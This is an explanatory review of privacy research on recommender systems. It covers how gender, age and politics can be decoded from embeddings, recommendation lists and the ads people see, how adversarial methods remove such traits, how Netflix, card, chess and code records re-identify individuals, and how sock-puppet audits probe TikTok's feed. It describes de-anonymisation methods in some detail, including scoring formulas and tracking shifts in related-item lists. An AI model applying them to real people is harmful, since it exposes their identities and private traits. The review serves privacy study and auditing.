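Probes don't detect every trait. Those of Feng and colleagues did no better than chance on age in one set of Last.fm records, with 19,972 users, but scored between 0.54 and 0.58 in another, with 130,046 users. The average item in the larger set had about 545 listeners, compared with 28 in the smaller one, so the larger set provided far more evidence about what each item's audience has in common. That may explain the difference, though nobody tested it.

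### Taking the trait out again

If a trait gets into the embeddings as a by-product, engineers can try to train it out. Ganhör and colleagues did this with an *adversary*, a second network that tries to predict the user's gender from the vector while the recommender is still learning. The two networks train against each other on the objective

min over recommender, max over adversary: L_rec − L_adv

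L_rec is the error in reconstructing the user's films, and L_adv is the adversary's error in predicting gender. Training adjusts the adversary to make L_adv small, and adjusts the recommender to make L_rec small and L_adv large. The aim is to find vectors that describe a person's taste but don't help the adversary predict gender. In practice, a single step serves both goals by multiplying the training signal by a negative number as it passes back from the adversary into the recommender. This pushes the recommender in the opposite direction from the one that would help the adversary.

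Afterwards the researchers discarded the adversary, froze the recommender and trained a new probe. Balanced accuracy for gender had fallen from 0.707 to 0.572 on films and from 0.717 to 0.609 on music. Some information about gender remained, and new probes consistently did better than the adversary had during training. An adversary's failure to beat guessing is therefore weak evidence that a trait has been removed.

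Hiding gender appeared to make the recommendations only slightly worse. Their NDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list, fell from 0.621 to 0.593 on films and from 0.211 to 0.206 on music. Even these drops probably overstate the effect of hiding gender, because the researchers took the ordinary recommender at its best moment in training and the adversarial one near the end, when both had started to fit the training data too closely. An ordinary recommender taken at the end scored 0.591 on films, slightly below the adversarial one.

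*Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) extended the method to remove gender and age together. This could hide them better than removing one at a time, again with a slight drop in quality.

Adversarial training can also make a trait easier to detect. When Feng and colleagues applied it to their neural-network recommender on the larger Last.fm set, a newly trained probe's balanced accuracy for gender rose from 0.716 to 0.982. They describe such training as unstable. One possible explanation is that the recommender keeps changing how it represents the two groups faster than the adversary can adapt. The adversary fails, but the groups' representations end up far apart, so a new probe separates them easily.

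Their own method, RAID, treats the embeddings of men and women as two clouds of points and computes a third cloud that lies between them. Instead of using an adversary, it trains the recommender to move both clouds towards the third while still predicting choices. The distance between clouds is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. To limit the damage, the larger group should move less than the smaller one, and the target cloud must not be too compact, or everyone's embedding would collapse into the same small region and lose information about taste as well as gender.

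The table gives the range across the three recommenders. The hit rate is the share of users whose top ten recommendations include an item held back from training.

| Data | Trait (score for guessing) | Balanced accuracy before | After RAID | Change in hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Gender (0.50) | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.50 | −8% to −15% |
| MovieLens-1M | Age, three groups (0.33) | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.33 to 0.38 | −5% to −15% |
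| Last.fm, smaller set | Gender (0.50) | 0.62 to 0.68 | 0.50 | −9% to −14% |
| Last.fm, smaller set | Age, three groups (0.33) | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.32 to 0.33 | −7% to −15% |
| Last.fm, larger set | Gender (0.50) | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.49 to 0.64 | 0% to −3% |
| Last.fm, larger set | Age, three groups (0.33) | 0.54 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 0% to −1% |

Feng and colleagues put the average loss at about 6 per cent, but it varies a good deal. The scores of 0.50 hold only for the type of probe in the table. On MovieLens-1M, a classifier built from many decision trees still reached 0.53 for gender. Another type of classifier scored 0.41, and an attacker who reversed its answers would get 0.59, so some information about gender may remain.

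### Whether the recommender uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that someone can decode a trait from the embeddings, but not whether the recommender uses that trait when it chooses items.

Suppose a recommender learns just one number for each user, a taste for romantic films, and that women's average is 1.1 standard deviations above men's. A probe given only this number would predict gender with a balanced accuracy of 0.71, about what Ganhör and colleagues found. But the recommender would treat a man and a woman with the same score identically, because it has learned only a taste that differs on average between the sexes.

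A real recommender might go further and raise its forecast for a film because a user's history resembles those of other women, even though the user has shown no interest in similar films. That would be closer to using gender, but the probe's score could be the same in both cases.

Removing a trait and checking whether the recommendations get worse doesn't quite settle whether the recommender relied on it. In the romance example, hiding gender would mean lowering every woman's score and raising every man's until the averages matched. Recommendations of romantic films would get worse, even though the recommender had never relied on gender itself.

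On the smaller Last.fm set, RAID cut the hit rate by 7 to 15 per cent even though the probes could not decode age at all beforehand. At least part of that drop therefore comes from the procedure itself, not from removing information about age. On the larger set, RAID lowered the probes' balanced accuracy for gender in the matrix-factorisation model from 0.71 to 0.49. The hit rate stayed at 10.5 per cent, so the model had encoded information about gender that it did not need to maintain that rate.

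A better experiment would keep the recommender fixed, shift one user's embedding along the probe's gender direction, and look at how the recommended items change. Both removal methods retrain the recommender, so they compare two different systems. Even the better experiment would shift the taste for romance along with everything else that correlates with gender. For some traits, it may be impossible to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the tastes that go with it, because the same numbers in the embedding represent both.

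### What a list of recommendations gives away

Few people can inspect a company's embeddings, but anyone looking over a user's shoulder can see the recommendations. The recommendations also help show whether the recommender uses the information about traits in its embeddings. It uses a user's embedding to choose the list, so if a trait can be inferred from the list, at least something correlated with that trait has influenced the choice of items.

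Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, tried to infer MovieLens-1M users' traits from lists of 20 films that a recommender had produced for them. They report accuracies of 0.764 for gender, 0.465 for seven age groups and 0.214 for 21 occupations. In this dataset, 71.7 per cent of users are men, 34.7 per cent are between 25 and 34, and 12.6 per cent are students, the most common occupation.

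| Trait | Always giving the commonest answer | Best result from the list alone | Best result with other users' histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.717 | 0.710 | 0.764 |
| Age, seven groups | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.465 |
| Occupation, 21 kinds | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.214 |

The classifiers did no better than guessing the most common answer for everyone when they had only the item numbers on the list and the traits of some other users to learn from. To get the higher figures, the analyst must have the viewing histories of up to 90 per cent of the other users and know the traits of up to 90 per cent.

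The method uses the histories to build an imitation of the recommender. Zhang and Liu trained three candidates and kept the one whose lists overlapped most with the real ones, at about 62 per cent. The imitation supplies embeddings for some films, and a language model generates the rest from their titles. The program then adds the 30 films most similar to the 20 on the user's list and classifies the user from a weighted average of all 50 embeddings. The extra films contain no new facts about the user, but they add information about which films are similar, so the program can apply what it learned from a user who was recommended one war film to a user who was recommended another.

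That leaves a gain of 4.7 percentage points for gender, 11.8 for age and 8.8 for occupation. Out of 100 people, the program gets the gender of about 76 right, while a person who had never seen a list would get 72.

Zhang and Liu also attacked FairMI, a recommender trained to keep private traits out of its embeddings. The best accuracy for gender fell from 0.764 to 0.739, which cut the attack's advantage over the 0.717 baseline by more than half. Zhang and Liu take the small drop in accuracy as a sign that their attack works well.

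Lists can also reveal earlier choices. Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, trained a network to infer a person's five previous clicks from ten items that a service had just shown them. It recovered up to 24 per cent of the clicks on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu and 88 per cent on a news site. However, the network had 50 guesses for the five clicks, and a few big stories may attract much of a news site's traffic. The 88 per cent is hard to interpret because the researchers did not compare it with the result of guessing the most popular stories. Replacing a fifth of the items shown on Zhihu with random ones reduced the leakage by about 40 per cent and recommendation accuracy by about 20 per cent.

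### Purchases that show up in public lists

Many shops publish lists that are not tailored to the visitor, such as "customers who bought this item also bought". Each list summarises the choices of thousands of people. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that an outsider can sometimes infer one person's purchases from these lists.

The attacker starts with items the target is known to own, perhaps from public reviews, and saves each item's related-items list every day. When the target buys something new, the shop's software records one more shared buyer between it and each of the old items, so the new item may enter or climb all of those lists at about the same time. A single movement is weak evidence, but if a title rises on the same day in the lists of five unrelated, obscure books, the most likely explanation is that somebody who owns all five has just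 bought it. The method doesn't work with bestsellers, because one more buyer doesn't visibly change their lists.

On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, the researchers followed three very active users for four months and assumed the attacker knew 200 of each user's books. The method made 58 guesses per user with a loose threshold, half of them correct, and six with a strict threshold, 90 per cent of them correct. To test it on more people, the researchers built a shop-like recommender from Netflix ratings and attacked about 1,570 users. The attack identified 4.5 per cent of their transactions in one month at 90 per cent accuracy.

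The researchers could not measure the accuracy of their inferences on Amazon because they had no purchase records to check against, so they offer three cases instead. In one, a film appeared within a day in the recommendation lists for five items that a customer had reviewed, and the customer reviewed the film within a month. People who review what they buy are easy targets, but most shoppers leave fewer traces.

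Calandrino and colleagues detected particular events, which is a different kind of leak from trait inference. In the Netflix simulation, an ordinary recommender would have ranked the typical film they uncovered below the target's thousand most likely choices. The method works best on people whose choices are unusual. It can work even if nothing inside the recommender represents a person, as long as the recommender has a table of which items go together, the table changes when people make choices, and outsiders can see those changes.

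### Reading people from the ads they see

The attacks on embeddings and lists of films needed examples of people whose traits the attacker already knew. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used no such examples, and neither did Zaman and Garimella's work on viewing histories. The study used 435,314 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. The participants had installed a browser plug-in that saved each ad, and they had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. The researchers used the questionnaires only to check the traits inferred from the ads.

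Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial language model, inferred each person's traits in three steps, without data on what the person clicked. First, it described each ad in words, including the product, the tone and any brands. Then it used the descriptions from one browsing session to predict the person's traits and write a short summary of the reasons. Finally, it used all the summaries for one person to make an overall prediction.

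Chen and colleagues compared the results with benchmarks based on national statistics, such as always guessing the most common answer in the Australian population. Their volunteers were far from typical. Only 3 per cent preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, the most common answer nationally, so always guessing it is right 3 per cent of the time, and almost any other method does better. Always guessing the most common answer within the sample is a harder benchmark to beat.

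| Trait | Commonest answer nationally | Commonest answer in the sample | Language model, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36.5% | 63.5% | 76.4% |
| Age, seven groups | 20.8% | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Employment | 56.7% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| Education | 21.8% | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| Party | 3.1% | 37.2% | 41.6% |
| Income, 12 brackets | 9.3% | 16.5% | 9.1% |

The gains for party, education and employment shrink to between 3 and 6 points. On party, the model still did better than someone who always answered "Labor", with an F1 score of 0.26 against 0.11 when all five party answers count equally. But the paper's claim that language models "accurately reconstruct" these three traits is too strong. The model did clearly better on gender and age, and its age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average.

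Advertisers can select gender and age directly when they buy an ad, so some of what the model decoded was the advertisers' own targeting. The study cannot separate that from what Facebook's software had learned about each person. Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed the options for targeting by political belief in 2022, partway through the period the data covers.

The model used its general knowledge of who tends to buy what instead of labelled examples, so an attacker can ask about a new trait by changing a sentence in the prompt. The attacker needs only the ads on the person's screen, not a log of their choices, and a browser extension with permission to read web pages can collect those ads. Chen and colleagues estimate that the model worked 52 times as fast as human annotators at less than a two-hundredth of the price.

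The main results also came from a cheap model. On a sample of 100 single sessions, it identified gender correctly in 60 per cent. Six human judges averaged 74 per cent on the same sessions, and GPT-5, a stronger model released in 2025, reached 76 per cent. For political party, the judges averaged 25 per cent and the best model reached 32 per cent. Both figures are lower than the accuracy of answering "Labor" every time in the full sample.

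## How many choices it takes to recognise one person

Guessing someone's gender or political party from the ads on their screen places them in a group of millions. *Re-identification* means finding out which individual an unnamed record belongs to. Trait inference relies on what the members of a group have in common, such as the films that many women and few men watch, whereas re-identification relies on whatever sets one person apart from everyone else. Nobody needs to know what that difference means, so a record that predicts someone's personality badly can still identify them very well.

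### Counting choices in bits

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of candidates. Halving the world's population of about 8 billion 33 times leaves about one person, so singling out one person takes 33 bits. Singling out one person among a thousand takes 10 bits.

A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, and it reaches that maximum only if people pick all the options equally often. Picking one film out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits, so it would take at least ten such picks to single out one person in the world. Real choices usually fall well short of the maximum because people tend to choose alike. If 95 per cent of people answer yes to a question and 5 per cent answer no, an answer carries on average

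−0.95·log₂ 0.95 − 0.05·log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

At that rate, collecting 33 bits takes about 115 answers, or more if the answers are related, as a person's opinions of similar films are.

The average hides a large difference between the two answers. A yes carries 0.07 bits because it rules out 5 per cent of the candidates, while a no carries 4.3 bits because it rules out 95 per cent. An option that one person in a thousand picks carries 10 bits. A few unusual choices can therefore do more to identify someone than a hundred ordinary ones.

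Bits of information only narrow down the candidates. Putting a name to a record also requires a second source that contains the person's name and some of the same choices.

### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better way to predict them. It had removed the names and left only the ratings and their dates. Its website assured subscribers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't find them reliably in the data.

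Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an attacker would have to know to find a particular subscriber. Without any knowledge, the attacker is 19 bits short, because log₂ 480,189 is about 19. Suppose the attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, with approximate ratings and dates. For every record in the data, the program computes

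score = Σᵢ wᵢ·( e^(−|ρᵢ − ρᵢ′|/1.5) + e^(−|dᵢ − dᵢ′|/30) )

The sum covers the films the attacker knows about. For film i, ρᵢ is the rating the attacker believes the target gave and ρᵢ′ is the rating in the record, while dᵢ and dᵢ′ are the corresponding dates in days. A perfect match on one film adds 2wᵢ, and a match that is one star and 30 days off adds about 0.9wᵢ. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus signs and absolute values, but the method only makes sense with them.)

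The weight wᵢ is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so rarely rated films count for more. A film with 50 raters counts almost three times as much as one with 100,000. This weighting is cautious, since the first film carries about 13 bits of information and the second about 2.

The program then checks how far the best match stands out. It divides the gap between the highest and second-highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is below 1.5, it reports no match. It needs this check because Netflix published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the target may not be in the data at all. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the program again, it usually reported correctly that the target was missing.

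| What the attacker knows | Subscribers singled out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of which may be wrong, with dates up to 14 days off | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates up to 3 days off | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, two of which may be wrong, and no dates | 84% |

For the 32 per cent of subscribers whom two ratings did not single out, the attacker lacked only about 3 bits of information, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates. Enthusiasts were not the only people who rated unusual films, as 90 per cent of subscribers had rated at least five outside the 500 most popular. Most subscribers had no close match in the data, even when the researchers compared only which films people had rated and ignored the ratings and dates. A list of what people watched could therefore be nearly as distinctive as their opinions.

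Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved that the number of facts an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. Suppose a stranger's record matches a randomly chosen fact about the target one time in ten. The expected number of strangers who match all of m facts is then at most N/10ᵐ, where N is the number of records. Eight facts bring this number below 0.01 for the 480,189 Netflix records, and twelve are enough for 8 billion records.

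The 99 per cent comes from a simulation, in which Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's facts from the target's own Netflix record and added errors. A real attacker would have to get those facts elsewhere, perhaps from a blog or a chat with a colleague. The researchers tried public ratings on the film site IMDb, whose rules limited them to a few dozen users. They found two apparent matches, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2 standard deviations. They could not confirm the two matches, and the sample was too small to estimate how many IMDb users someone could identify this way. They also found two acquaintances in the data, but they had those people's full Netflix histories, with 306 and 229 ratings.

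Once the researchers had linked an IMDb user to a record, they could read all his other ratings. They inferred his politics from his strong opinions on *Fahrenheit 9/11*, guessed at his religious views from his ratings of two films about Jesus, and wondered whether his dislike of *Super Size Me* implied something about his weight. Re-identification gave them the ratings, but their conclusions about him were ordinary trait inference, and nobody checked them.

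### Card payments, and what "unique" means

Purchases are about as distinctive as film ratings. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of credit-card records for 1.1 million people at 10,000 stores. The records contained no names or account numbers, but a random number linked the purchases made on each card (MIT Media Lab's summary of the study, *Unique in the Shopping Mall*). For 90 per cent of people, the places and times of four purchases were enough to single out their card. Singling out one person among 1.1 million takes about 20 bits of information, so each purchase supplied roughly five.

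Knowing the price as well raised the risk of re-identification by 22 per cent on average. Making the places, times or prices less precise gave little protection. Women were easier to re-identify than men.

The study drew published challenges. The library listing for *Unique in the shopping mall* (2021) includes two replies by de Montjoye and co-authors, one to a formal Comment on the paper and one titled *Assessing data intrusion threats*. One problem with any uniqueness figure is that a card can be unique in the data even if its owner is not unique in the population.

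Suppose the 1.1 million people were a random tenth of all shoppers, and that everyone's purchases were equally distinctive. For a given person, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody else in that tenth made the same four purchases. The chance that nobody else among all shoppers did is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An attacker who found a matching card could then easily have the wrong person, unless they already knew that the target was in the data, for example because they knew which bank had issued the card.

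Narayanan and Shmatikov faced the same problem with Netflix's sample, and their check for a missing target was one way to address it. They also argued that if people in a random sample have no near-twins, the full data is unlikely to contain many either. The card study's 90 per cent is best read as the success rate of an attacker who knows four purchases and that the target is in the data.

### Recognising chess players by their moves

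Films and shops have obvious links to the rest of a person's life. A chess position offers everyone the same legal moves, and none of them has anything to do with people. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, tested whether moves can still identify a player. They used fast games from Lichess, a free chess website, and a method adapted from software that recognises speakers by their voices. It has three stages:

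1. A neural network takes the board before and after each of the player's moves and turns the move into 320 numbers.
2. A transformer combines the moves of one game into a vector of 512 numbers.
3. The program averages the vectors of many games to get one vector for the player.

The networks were trained on 63.7 million games by 16,181 amateurs, and nobody had to define a style or describe a player. Each batch contained 20 games from each of 40 players, and training adjusted the networks so that each game's vector lay close to the average of the same player's other games and far from the averages of the other 39 players.

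To recognise someone, the program needs *reference games*, games each candidate played under a known name. The researchers gave it 100 reference games per candidate and 100 games by the unknown player. It computes a vector from each set and picks the candidate whose vector is closest in direction to the unknown player's. Accuracy rose steeply with the first few games and began to level off at about 50. The program recognised new players as often as those whose games it had trained on.

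In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict the moves of all players and gave each player 256 adjustable numbers that shift its predictions towards that player's habits. To identify an unknown player, they fitted a new set of 256 numbers to that player's games and looked for the known player whose numbers were closest.

| Study | Players to recognise | Candidates | Bits needed | Correct from move 15 on | Correct with whole games |
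|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | Amateurs with at least 10,000 games | 2,844 | 11.5 | 86% | 98% |
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | Amateurs with at least 1,000 games | 41,184 | 15.3 | 54% | – |
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | Top-ranked players | 2,157 | 11.1 | 31% | – |
| Omi and colleagues | Amateurs in the training data | 47,864 | 15.5 | – | 94% |
| Omi and colleagues | Amateurs new to the model | 10,000 | 13.3 | – | 88% |

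Players are much easier to recognise from games that include the opening moves, because they memorise a few openings and repeat them. A crude program that used only a player's first five moves recognised 93 per cent of the amateurs among 2,844 candidates. Given only the moves from move 15 onward, the program recognised 24 per cent and the neural network 86 per cent, so the network was using more than memorised sequences. It was also using more than playing strength, since it recognised 93 per cent of players within a narrow range of ratings.

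Omi and colleagues used whole games, so their 94 per cent should be compared with the 98 per cent, not the 54 per cent. On that comparison, accuracy falls only slightly when there are 17 times as many candidates. The larger drop to 54 per cent may be partly due to the kind of players that McIlroy-Young and colleagues added. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on models that imitate grandmasters, points out that people who have played fewer games have less settled habits.

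A model can recognise players even when each move gives little information about who made it. Omi and colleagues' shared model predicted 54.4 per cent of moves correctly, and adding the personal numbers raised this only to 59.0 per cent. Singling out one player among 47,864 takes 15.5 bits of information. If a player makes about 30 moves per game, 100 games contain 3,000 moves, so each move needs to supply only about 0.005 bits on average. The same method recognised 86.7 per cent of players among 2,000 candidates in Rocket League, a video game in which people play football with cars.

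### Why strong players are harder to tell apart

McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave the program fewer candidates to choose from for top-ranked players than for amateurs, yet it recognised less than a third of the top-ranked players. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers added all 2,844 amateurs to the list of candidates, so the program was mainly confusing strong players with one another. This is probably because strong players find the best move more often, and a move that everybody plays in a position doesn't help identify who played it.

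However, the program had trained only on amateurs, half the top players came from another website, and their games tended to be faster. *Mixture of Masters* describes a further experiment from the same research, in which the team trained a version only on top players. It recognised only 27 per cent of them, despite having trained on other games they had played, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. But this version had trained on fewer than 2,000 players, and one trained on 400 amateurs had also done badly, recognising about 20 per cent of ordinary players. The experiment did not separate the effect of skill from the effect of training on fewer players.

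*Mixture of Masters* also reports a test with ten of the world's best players and 1,000 training games for each. The right player was among the program's first three guesses 68 per cent of the time (30 per cent by chance) and among its first five 80 per cent of the time (50 per cent by chance). The researchers left out training games in which the opponent had blundered, because the best replies are then mostly forced. More recently, in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo and Rautureau (2026) compared the overall distribution of players' moves instead of counting exact matches, and could also tell individual players apart this way.

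*Mixture of Masters* reports a survey of 50 people, mostly from a university chess tournament. Eighty per cent agreed that professionals are recognisable from their moves, and 70 per cent agreed that style would lose its meaning if chess were solved, meaning that the best move in every position was known. The second view is right if players know the best move and there is only one, because their moves would then carry zero bits of information about who is playing. If several moves are equally good, even perfect players could have habits in which one they choose.

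### Programmers and their code

Programmers have more freedom than chess players, because they can write the same program in many ways. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) used solutions from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone works on the same problems. With ordinary projects, a classifier might learn only what each person programs, such as network code or menus, and not how they write it.

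The researchers took some 120,000 measurements from the files, covering layout (such as tabs and spaces), vocabulary (such as variable names) and syntax (how the parts of a program nest inside one another). They kept the 928 that were informative on their own and trained a random forest on them. Given eight files per person, averaging about 70 lines each, the model identified who wrote a ninth file 98 per cent of the time among 250 programmers from different years. It was right 95 per cent of the time when all 250 had solved the same nine problems. For 1,600 programmers, the paper gives both 93 and 94 per cent. A preliminary version for the language Python, which used only syntax, was right 54 per cent of the time among 229 programmers.

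Disguising the surface of the code did little to hide who had written it. A tool that changed names and removed comments and spacing left accuracy at 99 per cent among 20 programmers. A more drastic tool, which changed how the program worked internally, cut accuracy from 96 to 67 per cent, but the disguised code was unreadable and took nine times as long to run. Style also lasted over time. A classifier trained on 25 people's files from 2012 correctly attributed 96 per cent of their files from 2014.

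More skilled programmers were easier to recognise, the opposite of the result in chess. Among 62 contestants who had solved 14 problems, accuracy was 99 per cent on the seven harder problems and 96 per cent on the seven easier ones. Among 62 who had solved only the seven easier problems, it was 91 per cent. Code was longer when the contestant was better or the problem was harder, and longer code contains more choices. A hard programming problem may also have many workable solutions, while a chess position often has one best move.

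When a problem does force programmers towards one solution, their code is harder to tell apart. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven language models to recognise 463 developers. The errors were concentrated in very short pieces of code and in tightly constrained problems, where different people write the same thing. On solutions from the practice site LeetCode, accuracy was 64 per cent for C++ and 94 per cent for C#. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute the difference to C++ programmers solving the problems in similar ways. But 142 people wrote the C++ solutions and only four wrote the C# ones, so the number of candidates may explain much of it.

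Someone who wants to recognise programmers no longer has to train a classifier. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose language models from 2024 one known file by each candidate and ran a tournament in which the best matches from small groups advanced to the next round. The models picked the right author 65 per cent of the time among 500 C++ programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and 68.7 per cent among 686 Java programmers. The files came from people's own projects, so their subject matter may have helped to identify the author, which contest problems rule out. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015) extended the work of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues to compiled programs, which have lost many of the features that help to identify an author, such as variable names.

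Code that people write with the help of AI may contain less of their own style. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite programs to hide who had written them. Success depended heavily on how they gave the instructions, and keeping the programs working was difficult. Code that people write themselves may also be changing. According to *code_transformed* (2025), programmers on GitHub increasingly name things the way language models do, for example with fewer single-letter variables, though the study can't establish that the models caused this.

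AI models also have recognisable styles. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) examines how to trace a C program to the model that wrote it. If a programmer accepts a model's code unchanged, the layout and names point to the model, and the programmer's own habits appear only in what they asked for and which version they kept.

### Making something and picking from a list

Choosing which version of a program to keep involves far fewer decisions than writing one. A programmer decides on every name and loop, and a chess player chooses among dozens of legal moves thousands of times. Someone who picks one of four finished programs reveals at most two bits of information, and almost none if one program is plainly the best, because nearly everyone would pick it. Netflix subscribers and card holders also chose from what others offered, but their options were closely tied to taste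 and daily life. None of these experiments tested whether people can be recognised from their choices among purely technical outputs.

Recognising a player is also different from knowing what that player values. The vectors of McIlroy-Young and colleagues group players by their favourite openings, even though the program was given only moves from the fifteenth on. With the personal numbers of Omi and colleagues, a program can predict about six moves in ten, so it is a human model, but only of how someone plays chess. McIlroy-Young and colleagues said their vectors might also reflect gender or nationality, but they could not test this because the Lichess data includes neither.

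## Experiments with test accounts on live video feeds

Video services keep their users' selection records and their recommenders private, but outsiders can create their own selection records and see how the recommender responds. They use *test accounts*, also called sock puppets, which are automated accounts that follow a script, such as watching every cooking video to the end and skipping everything else. A control account joins at the same time from the same country and behaves the same way except for the behaviour being tested. If the two feeds then differ by more than chance would produce, that behaviour caused the difference.

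Chance alone makes the feeds of identical test accounts differ widely. In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts that scrolled through the feed identically. About two thirds of all the videos shown to a pair appeared in only one of the two feeds. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the feeds of identical accounts differ before they can attribute a difference to what the accounts were programmed to do.

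### From 25 searched videos to nearly half the feed

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's main feed through its phone app, which accounts for most of its traffic. Most earlier audits had used the website. For each of three topics, an account searched for the topic and watched the first 25 videos it found. It then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the others within two seconds. A control account made no searches and skipped everything.

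| Topic | On-topic videos, interested account | On-topic videos, control account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 of 200 (44.5%) | 17 of 200 (8.5%) |
| Sports betting | 89 of 200 (44.5%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Fitness | 76 of 200 (38%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |

Two hundred videos is less than a day's viewing for the TikTok users who donated their histories to Masood and colleagues. The true figures for cooking are probably somewhat higher in both columns, because the language model that labelled the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking videos when checked against human judges.

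The searches probably contributed to this result. A search names the topic, whereas an account that only watches has to wait for a video on it to appear. At the control accounts' rates, that would take about 12 videos for cooking and about 67 for betting. The equal shares for cooking and betting therefore don't show that watching alone reveals a rare interest as quickly as a common one.

### Copying a watch history to a new account

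For the next stages, Kaplan and colleagues needed several accounts with exactly the same history. The TikTok app reports what the user watches and skips to the company's servers. The researchers recorded these reports from one account, rewrote them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them to the servers again, without the new account having played any of the videos.

To check that this worked, the researchers started with an account that had watched cooking videos in its ordinary feed without searching for any. They copied its history to four new accounts and set up three more with no history. Then they fetched the next 200 videos for all eight, using a request that reports no viewing back to TikTok, so that the measurement would not change the feeds. The four copies received considerably more cooking videos than the accounts with no history, and their feeds were statistically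 indistinguishable from the original's.

This is direct evidence that an account's record of watched and skipped videos contains its profile. The copies had the original's record and the blank accounts did not, but the two groups were alike in everything else the researchers controlled. The result also shows that watching can personalise a feed without any searches, at least for a topic as common as cooking.

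The check could still have missed cases where only part of the profile transferred. If cooking made up 40 per cent of the original's feed, a copy's share could have differed by about 12 percentage points without the difference being significant at the researchers' 99 per cent confidence level.

### Skipping and pressing "not interested"

Copying an account let the researchers test different behavior from the same viewing history. They ran six copies of a cooking account through another 200 videos each. Two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then marked it "not interested".

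| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 16% |
| Watched, then pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share of cooking videos roughly in half. Pressing the button cut it by 84 per cent, to a level not significantly different from that of an account with no history. The accounts that used the button had first watched every cooking video, which would normally count in the topic's favour, so the explicit judgement outweighed the viewing.

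Even for the accounts that kept watching, the share of cooking videos was below the 44.5 per cent in the first stage. The reason may be that the copied histories left out the 25 searched videos, but the researchers did not test this.

They then compared skipping videos to using the button, with five runs for each topic. Using the button led to significantly fewer on-topic videos in 10 of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no significant difference. Finally, one account from each pair went back to watching the topic for 200 videos, while its twin kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a *relapse* if the first account received significantly more on-topic videos than its twin.

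| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse could mean that TikTok had kept a record of the old interest, or that it had learned the interest again from the new watching. To tell which, the researchers would have needed an account with no history that started watching the topic at the same time, but their control accounts all kept skipping. Betting may have shown the smallest relapse because betting videos are rare, so an account has few chances to watch one.

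In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had test accounts watch 40 videos on a topic such as right-wing politics, then try one of six ways to remove it from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best on the home page, where it removed 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations on average. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic among the suggestions beside a playing video.

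However, 44 per cent of the 300 American adults in their survey did not know the button existed. TikTok's version is also easy to miss, because users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it. So most of what a feed records about unwanted videos probably comes from skips, which were the weaker signal in most of the TikTok runs.

### Watching compared with liking and following

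A 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation popularized the idea that TikTok can work out a person's interests from watch time alone. The newspaper ran more than 100 automated accounts. According to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*, the accounts signaled their interests only by pausing on certain videos or rewatching them. 9to5Mac reported that TikTok learned many of these interests in less than two hours and some in under 40 minutes.

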